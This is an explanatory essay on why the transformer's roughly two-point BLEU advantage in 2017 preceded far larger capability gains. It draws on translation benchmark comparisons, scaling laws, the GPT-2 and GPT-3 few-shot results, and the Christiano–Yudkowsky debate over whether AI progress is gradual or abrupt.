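# Why changes in neural network architecture can barely move benchmark scores and still yield much more capable systems

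## The question and the concepts it needs

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for machine translation. The paper reported that the transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, about two points above the best earlier system, which scored 26.36. These scores use the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the word sequences in a translation overlap with those in human reference translations.

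Within a few years developers were building nearly all leading language models on the transformer. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) described it as the default choice for sequential data of any kind, and the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it "the standard architecture for building large language models". A two-point margin gave little reason to expect this. One question is why such a small difference in score came before such a large difference in what people could build. Another is how general the pattern is. The transformer may simply be the case that everyone remembers. There is some reason to suspect this, because when Narang and colleagues tested a wide range of later changes to the transformer under common conditions, most of them brought no meaningful improvement.

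### What an architecture is

A neural network's architecture specifies which operations the network applies, in what order, and which parts receive the outputs of which others. It does not set the values of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the network's outputs. Two models can therefore share an architecture and have almost nothing else in common. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters.

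Four other ingredients go into a finished system, and it is easy to credit the architecture with their effects.

- Model size is the number of parameters. In a standard transformer it comes to roughly 12 × (number of layers) × (width)², so a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion. A developer can add layers or widen them and leave the wiring alone.
- Data means the text from which the model learns, including how carefully someone has filtered it.
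- The training recipe covers the rule for adjusting the parameters, the size of each adjustment, the number of examples per step and the length of the run.
- Post-training is whatever follows the long first stage of learning from a large dataset (pre-training). It typically includes further training on examples of the desired behaviour, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

Published figures don't separate these categories as cleanly as this list does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" to cover both the architecture and the training recipe. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may come from better data. A figure for algorithmic progress therefore doesn't measure the contribution of architecture alone.

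### The LSTM and attention

Before 2017 the leading architecture for language was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which dates from the 1990s. It is a recurrent network, which means it reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and carries a memory of fixed size from each step to the next. In the notation of *xLSTM* (2024), a proposal to modernise the design, the memory at step t is c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·z_t, where z_t is candidate new content, and f_t and i_t are "gates", values between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. When f_t is close to 1 and i_t is close to 0, the old content passes through almost unchanged, which is how an LSTM can retain something over a long stretch of text. Another gate sets how much of the memory reaches the output. This design has two drawbacks. Everything the network retains about a text has to fit into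 the same fixed-size memory, however long the text is. And because each step needs the result of the one before, the steps cannot run in parallel, which wastes much of the capacity of chips that do thousands of operations at once.

Attention is an operation that lets each token in a text take a weighted mix of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on their content. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To score each token available to the current one, the network multiplies the current token's query by that token's key entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by a constant that keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If three earlier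 tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the output is mostly the value of the highest-scoring token.

Earlier translation systems had added attention to recurrent networks. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention, alternating it with a small network that processes each position separately. In the transformers that generate text, each token has direct access to every earlier token. A word 1,000 tokens back is one step away, whereas in an LSTM its influence has to survive 1,000 updates of the memory. During training, when the whole text is already known, the hardware can also process all positions at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling a text quadruples the comparisons but only doubles the work of an LSTM.

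### Loss, perplexity and benchmarks

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "blue" and "green" are likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", but "refrigerator" is not. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. Loss is the average of these penalties, and lower is better.

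If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats, and the loss is their average, 1.39 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* describes it as a kind of branching factor. A model that gave equal probability to every token in the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8.

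How large an improvement looks depends on whether it is reported as loss or perplexity. A fall of 0.1 nats in loss takes perplexity from 4 to 3.6, but from 60 to 54. Both measures are averages, so an improvement on one token counts for less in a longer text. If the model in the example raises its probability for the third token from 1/8 to 1/4, the loss drops from 1.39 to 1.16, but in a text of 10,000 tokens the same improvement on one token would barely change the loss. Perplexities are also not directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, a problem that Taylor and McCoy set out to correct in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*.

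A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. Examples are BLEU on a given set of sentences and the share of correct answers on a set of exam questions. Fixing the items makes results comparable from year to year, but it also means that an ability no item requires cannot affect the score. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

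### Compute and scaling laws

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train or run a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the compute for training a transformer as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, for a total of six. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The estimate leaves out the attention comparisons, which are a small share of the total unless the text is long relative to the network's width.

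A scaling law is a fitted curve, usually a power law, that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size or data. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with the best model size for each compute budget, loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is compute. The power, called the scaling exponent, sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Here it is so small that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the law became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude, so small models help predict the loss of large ones that take far more compute to train.

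When loss falls slowly with added compute, even a small reduction in loss takes much more compute. On this curve, lowering the loss by 5 per cent takes about 2.8 times the compute. This figure is rough, because the simple power law lets loss approach zero, and real text is never fully predictable. Gundlach and colleagues subtract an unavoidable loss of 1.9 nats before fitting their own curves, which changes the conversion.

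A better architecture can lower the whole loss curve by a constant factor, or it can change the exponent, so that its advantage grows with compute. A change in the exponent is not guaranteed. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) compared two noticeably different recurrent designs and found almost the same exponent for how loss falls with more data.

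### Three meanings of "gain"

Suppose that a new design has a 5 per cent lower loss than the old one when both receive the same training compute, and that the old design would need 2.8 times the compute to catch up. The factor of 2.8 is the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI pictures both kinds of improvement on a single graph of capability against compute, where the vertical gap between the old and new curves is the difference in capability at equal compute, and the horizontal gap is the difference in compute at equal capability. The vertical gap can look trivial even when the horizontal one is large. The gap can also vary along the curve, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute and not as one number.

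"Equal cost" needs a unit, too. Narang and colleagues held either the parameter count or the number of operations roughly constant in most of their comparisons, and the choice can matter a lot. One variant, the Universal Transformer, applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it has few parameters, but it needed about four times the operations of their baseline. Cost can also be measured in time. Two designs with identical operation counts can take very different amounts of time if only one of them lets the hardware work in parallel.

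The remaining meaning of "gain" is a new ability that the test does not measure. A translation benchmark made of separate sentences does not test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt (few-shot learning). A design that made this possible would not score higher for it, however much compute it used.

### The candidate explanations

Several mechanisms could connect a small gain in score with a large gain in use, and more than one may operate at once:

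- The advantage grows with scale, so the small models on which researchers first compare designs understate it.
- The gain is in cost: the new design reaches a similar score with less computation or in less time, and developers spend the savings on bigger models.
- An average hides one ability, because a design can improve greatly on a few kinds of token, such as a name that last appeared pages earlier, and barely move the overall loss.
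- The score scale is nonlinear, so a small step in loss or accuracy can take a long task from usually failing to usually succeeding.
- The test omits what is new, since whoever wrote the items did not anticipate that a system might do it.

The rival explanation is that the later progress came from scale, data and training methods, and that the transformer was merely the design in use while developers improved them. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives this serious support. In its small-scale experiments, better data accounted for considerably more of the efficiency gains between 2019 and 2025 than better model recipes did. But the recipes compared were all transformers, so the result applies to refinements made after 2017 and is only weak evidence about the step from the LSTM to the transformer. Patel and Han also think that work on models contributed mainly by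 making larger amounts of compute usable. If that is right, the rival explanation partly overlaps with the one about cost, because the progress came from scale but the architecture made that scale practical. The main question is what an LSTM would have achieved with the same data, compute and years of tuning. Running that experiment at the size of a leading model would be extremely expensive, so most of the evidence is indirect.

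### What each kind of evidence can show

The historical record covers real systems at full size and shows the order of events, but causes are hard to separate because developers usually changed the size, the data and the training recipe between one well-known model and the next. Theory can prove, under stated assumptions, that a mechanism is possible or that a certain design must fail at a certain task. Only measurement can show whether trained models satisfy those assumptions.

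Controlled experiments come closest to isolating the effect of architecture, because the experimenter changes the architecture and tries to hold everything else constant. But the models tested are small. The largest model in the LSTM comparison by Gundlach and colleagues had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude of compute. Tuning is a subtler problem, because a familiar design that has been tuned for years can beat a better one that nobody yet knows how to train well.

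Statistical studies of past progress avoid the problem of size by drawing on many published models, including large ones. But later models tended to use both more compute and better data, which makes it hard to separate the causes of progress. Including error bars, the estimates of yearly pre-training efficiency gains that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, which is too wide to show precisely how much each cause contributed.

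Evidence from deployed systems shows what users get, how fast and at what price. But companies seldom publish the full architecture of their best models or change only the architecture between releases. Studies of benchmarks can establish how closely scores track practical usefulness, and so how much a two-point difference is likely to matter, but they cannot identify which ingredient of a system produced the difference.

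## The transformer on the translation benchmarks of 2017 and 2018

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on English-to-German and English-to-French translation, using tasks from WMT 2014, a public competition. The German task had about 4.5 million sentence pairs for training, and the French task had 36 million. They compared their scores with published results for older designs. GNMT, which Google had introduced in Google Translate in 2016, was a stack of recurrent LSTM layers with attention between its two halves. Deep-Att and MoE were also recurrent. ConvS2S was convolutional, with each layer combining a word with its neighbours inside a fixed window. Some of the older results came from ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. An ensemble scores higher than a single model, but these took about eight times as much computation to train.

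| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | German training FLOPs | French training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Att | – | 39.2 | – | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Deep-Att ensemble | – | 40.4 | – | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
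| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big transformer beat the best ensemble by two points for German but only half a point for French. The base model's French score was lower than that of every older system in the table. The reported scores are also slightly uncertain, since the paper's text gives 41.0 for French and its table gives 41.8. In the conference abstract, Vaswani and colleagues report 27.5 for German, from a somewhat smaller model, which would reduce the lead to about one point.

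### Why attention trains faster

All these systems have an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time. During training the correct translation is available from the start, but an LSTM still has to process each sentence in order. Each layer needs 50 consecutive steps to process a 50-token sentence, and each step is a small calculation that leaves most of a graphics chip (GPU) idle. Developers can use the idle capacity by processing many sentences at once, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many fit when the sentences are long.

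In an attention layer, the queries, keys and values depend only on the layer's input, so the chip can compute them for all the tokens in a 50-token sentence in one large matrix multiplication. A second multiplication compares every query with every key, giving a 50 × 50 grid of scores, and a third mixes the values using weights derived from those scores. In the decoder, a mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero and the model cannot use the word it must predict. The layers still run one after another, but the number of consecutive steps in each layer no longer grows with the length of the sentence.

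Attention can also need fewer operations than recurrence. The number of operations grows with n²d in an attention layer and with nd² in a recurrent layer, where n is the number of tokens and d is the width of the network. For 50 tokens and a width of 512, n²d is about 1.3 million and nd² is about 13 million. But this comparison leaves out the other parts of a transformer layer, which also need a lot of computation, so a whole transformer doesn't necessarily do less arithmetic than a recurrent network of similar size.

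Convolutional networks can also be trained in parallel, but distant words in them can influence each other only through several layers. The transformer trains in parallel and connects distant words directly. Like the older systems, however, it still has to produce the words one by one when it translates a new sentence, because each word depends on those before it.

### How much compute the transformer saved

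According to the paper's abstract, the transformer needed "a small fraction" of the training compute of the best earlier models. The size of that fraction depends heavily on which models one compares. For German, the big transformer and the single GNMT model used the same amount of compute, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, though the transformer scored 3.8 points higher. For French, the ConvS2S ensemble used 52 times as much compute as the big transformer and scored slightly lower.

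Estimating how much compute an older system would have needed to match the transformer's score gives much larger figures. Going from one Deep-Att model to an ensemble multiplied the compute by eight and added 1.2 points on French. If each further factor of eight added 1.2 points, matching the transformer's 41.8 would take about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 390 times what the transformer used. The same calculation gives about 140 times for GNMT. Both estimates assume that an old system could only be improved by training more copies of it. That is a very inefficient use of compute, and a team with that budget would surely have tried a bigger model first.

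Earlier teams spent between 6 and 16 times as much compute on French as on German, presumably because there was eight times as much French data. Vaswani and colleagues gave the transformer the same compute budget for both languages, which makes the saving on French look bigger and may also be why the base model did so badly on French.

It seems fairest to leave out the ensembles and count only cases in which the transformer scored higher. For German, the base model beat all three older single models with between a seventh and a third of their training compute. For French, the big model beat all four with between a sixth and a quarter. These figures give lower bounds on the saving at equal performance, since the transformer also scored higher. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the transformer needed 9 times less compute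 than GNMT to reach the same performance. Their better-known figure of 61 times is relative to an LSTM system from 2014 that had no attention, so it covers three years of progress in translation and not just the step to the transformer.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated each of these FLOP figures, rather than counting operations, by multiplying training time by the number of chips and by an estimate of each chip's sustained speed. For example, 3.5 days on eight chips at 9.5 trillion operations per second comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹. This method counts a chip's idle capacity as computation. That is reasonable for estimating the cost of training, but it means that part of the measured saving comes from better use of the hardware.

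### A recurrent model with the transformer's techniques

New architectures tend to come with new training techniques, many of which would also work on older designs. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) tried to separate their effects. The group worked at Google and included six of the eight people who wrote the transformer paper, so it had no obvious reason to favour recurrent networks.

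They started from GNMT and built a new recurrent model, RNMT+, which still consisted of LSTM layers. They added several techniques that the transformer used:

- Label smoothing trains the model to leave a little probability for words other than the correct one.
- Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside each layer so that they stay in a workable range.
- Multi-head attention runs several attention operations side by side, each with its own learned weights.

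They also trained the model synchronously, so that all chips finished a step before the parameters changed, and gradually increased the size of the parameter adjustments at the start of training. They made every encoder layer read the sentence in both directions. Some of these changes were to the architecture, so RNMT+ differed from GNMT in more than its training. But it was still recurrent and processed tokens in order.

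Chen and colleagues then trained the competing designs in one framework on the same data, taking only the GNMT scores from the earlier publication.

| Model | German BLEU | French BLEU | GPUs | Training time, German / French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.67 | 38.95 | – | – |
| ConvS2S | 25.01 | 39.49 | 32 | 20 h / 438 h |
| Transformer (base) | 27.26 | 39.43 | 16 | 17 h / 90 h |
| Transformer (big) | 27.94 | 40.73 | 16 | 48 h / 120 h |
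| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 41.00 | 32 | 40 h / 120 h |

The transformer had scored 3.3 points higher than GNMT on German, but the improved recurrent model scored half a point higher than the transformer. The transformer's scores are slightly lower here than in the original paper, partly because Chen and colleagues left out some processing of the output text that they found added about 0.6 points.

They also removed the techniques one at a time on the French task. Without synchronous training, RNMT+ fell from 41.00 to 39.68. Without multi-head attention, RNMT+ fell to 40.44 and the big transformer fell from 40.73 to 39.83. Without layer normalisation, neither model trained stably. Removing one technique could thus lower a score by several times the 0.27 points that separated the two architectures.

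The two designs differed clearly in training speed. RNMT+ had about as many parameters as the big transformer and needed about 10 per cent fewer operations per sentence, but each chip processed only 30 training examples per second, compared with 50 for the transformer. By these figures, the same chip performed nearly twice as many operations per second when training the transformer. Chen and colleagues compensated by training RNMT+ on twice as many chips, so on French it used twice the chip time to score a quarter of a point higher.

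### What the benchmark could not distinguish

In 2018, the recurrent model scored higher on BLEU than the transformer, and hybrids scored higher still. The best combinations of transformer and LSTM layers that Chen and colleagues tried reached 28.84 on German and 41.67 on French. Yet virtually every system in the WMT 2018 news task used the transformer, according to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field. Speed is a likely reason. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) names faster and easier training as the main strength of non-recurrent networks.

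So and colleagues used an automated search, with translation quality as its target, to find a design better than the transformer. The result, the Evolved Transformer, beat the original by 0.7 points at a small size and set a new record of 29.8 on translation into German at a large one. It did not replace the transformer as the standard design, even though it scored higher on the benchmark that had established the transformer's reputation.

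The scores also changed for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that a better training recipe raised the big transformer's scores from 28.4 to 29.3 on German and from 41.8 to 43.2 on French. With a standardised scoring tool, the same model scored 28.6 and 41.4. The scoring convention alone changed the French score by 1.8 points, more than three times the transformer's original lead over the best ensemble.

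The 2018 benchmark scores could not show whether one of these designs would go on improving with scale and the other would not, because they came from models of only one or two sizes per design, on one fixed dataset per language. When Kaplan and colleagues later trained LSTMs and transformers on ordinary text at a range of sizes, the transformers did better. That doesn't show that RNMT+ in particular would have failed, because it had attention between encoder and decoder, and nobody seems to have trained it at the size of a model like GPT-3.

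Vaswani and colleagues also reported one result that hinted that the transformer could be useful beyond translation. They trained a four-layer transformer to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences, using only 40,000 sentences and very little tuning. It scored 91.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 88.3 for an earlier general-purpose recurrent model and 91.7 for a specialised recurrent parser.

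### What two BLEU points mean to a reader

Even for translation, BLEU is a rough guide to what people prefer. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, compared automatic scores with 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 translation systems at Microsoft. Bilingual raters scored each translated sentence from 0 to 100. BLEU put 74.6 per cent of the 3,344 pairs of systems in the same order as the raters. In 203 pairs, the raters preferred the system with the lower BLEU score by a statistically significant margin. In half of those, the BLEU gap was 1.3 points or more.

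The follow-up study, *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), converts score gaps into rates of agreement with human raters. A gap of two points matches the human ranking about 77 per cent of the time. The rate is about 90 per cent when one system is a revised version of the other, but only about 55 per cent when the systems are unrelated. The transformer and its rivals in 2017 were closer to the unrelated case, so the transformer's two-point lead was weak evidence that readers would notice an improvement. The gaps between RNMT+ and the big transformer were even weaker evidence, since a gap of 0.27 points corresponds to 50 per cent agreement, the rate expected by chance. These rates come from systems that Microsoft evaluated from 2018 onwards, so they may not apply exactly to older ones.

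Translations can also improve a lot while BLEU rises only a little. Ye and Toral (2020), in *Fine-grained Human Evaluation of Transformer and Recurrent Approaches to Neural Machine Translation*, classified the errors in English-to-Chinese translations of news. The best transformer system made 31 per cent fewer errors than the best recurrent one, and significantly fewer in 10 of 22 categories. Readers would probably notice a reduction that large, though factors other than architecture may have contributed to it, because the study compared finished systems.

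BLEU can miss such improvements because it gives no extra weight to a word that changes the meaning. Google Research's *Transformer*, the blog post that announced the design, gives two sentences in which "it" refers first to an animal and then to a street. The two nouns have different genders in French, so the translation of "it" has to change. The transformer got both sentences right, and the Google Translate of the time did not. Google chose the example, but it shows how an error in one short word can mislead the reader and hardly affect the score.

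Reliance on BLEU may also have led developers to discard good models. In the 2021 study, Kocmi and colleagues separately examined pairs of old and new versions of Microsoft's own system. BLEU agreed with the raters on 99.4 per cent of these pairs, more than any other metric. When they compared Microsoft's systems with those of other companies, BLEU did worse than most of the newer metrics. They explain the difference by saying that Microsoft's developers had already rejected any new version with a lower BLEU score, including some that people would have preferred. They call this evidence indirect because nobody went back to evaluate the rejected versions.

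### The transformer in Google Translate

Google had replaced GNMT in its translation service with models that had a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder, according to *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020). Google's experiments suggested that most of the gain in quality came from the encoder. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose transformer encoder with an RNMT+ decoder scored 41.12 on French, while the reverse combination scored 39.92. The recurrent decoder was also much faster at producing translations, the stage at which the transformer cannot process all positions at once.

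The new models scored an average of 5 BLEU points higher than the GNMT models across more than 100 languages, and 7 points higher for the 50 languages with the least training data. Side-by-side human evaluations confirmed the improvement. Caswell and Liang compare its size to the gain from Google's switch to neural translation four years earlier. But besides changing the architecture, the company had collected cleaner data from the web, filtered out noisy examples during training, generated artificial sentence pairs, and trained a single large model on many languages so that those with little data could benefit from related ones. Caswell and Liang do not break the 5 points down by cause, so the architecture's share is unknown.

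## From falling perplexity to few-shot learning: the GPT record and the dispute over it

While Google was adapting the transformer for its translation service, OpenAI was training transformers to predict the next token of ordinary text. Between 2018 and 2020 it published three such models, GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which grew about 1,500-fold in size with little change in architecture. Loss fell smoothly, but people could use the later models for a much wider range of tasks. In 2021 several AI researchers and writers argued about whether anyone could have foreseen this from the perplexity figures.

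### Three models in two years

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Longest input | Penn Treebank perplexity | How a user sets a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | 117 million | 7,000 books | 512 tokens | – | Train the model further on labelled examples |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | 1,024 tokens | 35.8 | Write a prompt, often with weak results |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 570 GB of web pages, plus books and Wikipedia | 2,048 tokens | 20.5 | Write a prompt that includes a few examples |

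In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. With almost no change to the network between tasks, it achieved the best published results on 9 of 12 benchmarks. Some of the margins were small, such as 1.5 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and 5.7 points on a set of school English exams. The model's perplexity on the books was 18.4, which is not comparable with the later figures because they were measured on different text.

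Developers no longer had to design a separate network for each task, but they still needed labelled data. The datasets in the paper range from about 2,500 to 550,000 examples.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes on the text of some eight million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted up. They measured perplexity on eight datasets without training on any of them, and the largest model set a record on seven. One of the seven was Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text that predates the modern internet. The earlier record on it was 46.5, and perplexity fell from 65.9 for the smallest model to 47.3, 40.3 and then 35.8 for the largest.

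GPT-2 could also attempt tasks with no fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the natural demonstrations of many tasks found in web pages. For example, a writer may quote a French sentence and then translate it into English. A model that can translate a little will predict the English words better, so learning to translate lowers its loss. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on a test of answering questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four baseline systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 examples.

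Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used the same architecture for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, except that in alternate layers each token attends only to some of the others, mostly nearby. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The loss continued to follow the power law that Kaplan and colleagues had found, with only slight deviations, over another two orders of magnitude of compute.

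### An ability that perplexity benchmarks did not test

In few-shot learning, the user writes some solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. The prompt typically has room for 10 to 100 examples. The model's parameters do not change, so whatever it learns about the task comes from the prompt. In one task that Brown and colleagues invented, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", which has a stray character between each pair of letters.

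Penn Treebank could not be used to measure few-shot learning because it is not divided into examples that can be put in a prompt, so Brown and colleagues reported only the ordinary perplexity. They also left out five other perplexity datasets that the GPT-2 paper had used, because GPT-3's training data contained all or much of their text. Few-shot learning is somewhat related to perplexity, since real text contains repeated patterns and a model that uses them well will have a lower loss. But perplexity is based on the average loss over every token in the text, which hides that benefit.

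Brown and colleagues' results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, illustrate the difference. Without examples, a model has no indication that the next word must be the last, so it gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. When they presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with solved examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.4 per cent. The same change reduced the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7 to 22.0 per cent. Each model had the same parameters in both conditions, and therefore the same perplexity on Penn Treebank.

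The table gives few-shot accuracy in per cent for six of the eight sizes. TriviaQA consists of factual questions.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | Removing stray characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 100.0 | 67.2 |

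Accuracy on TriviaQA rises fairly smoothly. On addition, a model about the size of GPT-2 is nearly useless, and most of the improvement comes above 6.7 billion parameters. Part of that jump may reflect the scoring rule, which gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. The stray-character task is probably the best evidence that the examples matter. The largest model solved 8.3 per cent of the items with only an instruction, 45.4 per cent with one example and 67.2 per cent with a hundred.

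GPT-3 did this better on some tasks than on others. With examples in the prompt, it correctly answered 29.9 per cent of the items in Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. That was far more than the 4 per cent GPT-2 managed without examples, but less than the 36.6 per cent of a much smaller fine-tuned model. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it almost never managed to spell a word backwards.

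The change was still large for users. Someone with no labelled dataset and no means of training a model could try a new task by typing a few examples. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018. Given a headline and three sample articles, GPT-3 could also write short news articles. Readers told these apart from human-written ones only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, compared with 76 per cent for the smallest model's articles.

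According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the ability to perform new tasks from few or no examples was "mostly absent" in GPT-2. This slightly understates GPT-2's ability to do tasks without examples, given its score on questions about a passage. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion in which researchers found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

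### The dispute over Penn Treebank

The argument about GPT-3 was part of a larger one about how abruptly AI will change the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that a very powerful AI system will follow slightly weaker ones that already have large effects. He reasoned that developers try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve fairly steadily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, responds to the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

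Yudkowsky accepts that there will always be some precursor, but he denies that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the impact. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained few new ideas over earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods of determining protein shapes, while the original AlphaFold was not. Christiano replies to a similar argument about chimpanzees and humans that evolution did not select animals for usefulness, so a sudden jump in usefulness there is weak evidence about technology that people deliberately improve.

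In an online discussion later in 2021, a commenter on Christiano's side plotted the best Penn Treebank perplexity over time. GPT-3's perplexity was below the trend, but the commenter estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same value in another year or two. On this reading, OpenAI had seen an opportunity to spend much more on compute than anyone else and had moved the field ahead by a year or two.

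Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had argued early on that larger models would become much more capable, replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, and that no one could tell from the graph at which value a model would begin to learn from examples, solve a particular benchmark, or earn enough to pay for its training. He suspected that the curve is smooth because it combines hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which improves quickly over a short range and then levels off, so the jumps average out.

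The commenter then made a narrower claim, that GPT-3's measured performance could be predictable even if the model was interesting. Gwern asked who in 2018 had predicted that few-shot learning would appear at roughly GPT-3's size. The commenter could not name anyone, but thought this was a far more specific question than whether language models would reach GPT-3's measured performance.

I take these to be two different claims, and both hold up reasonably well.

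The GPT figures support Gwern on whether the new abilities could have been foreseen. Converted to loss, Penn Treebank perplexity fell by 0.61 nats per word from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, and by 0.56 from the largest GPT-2 to GPT-3. No one could tell from those two numbers that the second step would bring reliable two-digit addition and the first would not. Before training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues thought that learning from examples might improve strongly with scale, and they built the model partly to find out. But they did not predict the loss at which any particular ability would appear.

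The commenter's best reply was that researchers do study how perplexity relates to other measures and often find a close relationship. The commenter cited Meena, a Google chatbot. People rated whether its answers made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation, and the average of the two ratings rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. The commenter expected abrupt relationships to be much rarer than smooth ones, but allowed that arithmetic might be an exception.

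GPT-3's results show both patterns, one on TriviaQA and the other on addition. Brown and colleagues also averaged accuracy over 42 benchmarks, and that average rises steadily with model size. So perplexity seems to be a decent guide to average quality on tasks that people already measure. The Meena result fits this description because Google had chosen the ratings and could collect them for weak models as well as strong ones. That result would not have helped anyone guess that a language model could learn an invented task from its prompt.

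### Opposite lessons, and a demand for bets

Yudkowsky concluded that smooth graphs offer little reassurance. The events that matter are milestones, such as a model becoming useful without retraining, and no one knew where they lay on the perplexity curve. He said that someone who had watched the same history on several other planets could locate them on the curve, but we have seen it only once.

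Christiano thought GPT-3 was closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Sceptics had predicted on weak grounds that the trends would break, but they continued for both perplexity and many individual tasks. He agreed that the model had really surprised people. He said he did not rely on perplexity alone, and was willing to forecast benchmark scores, the jobs AI does and how much people pay for it.

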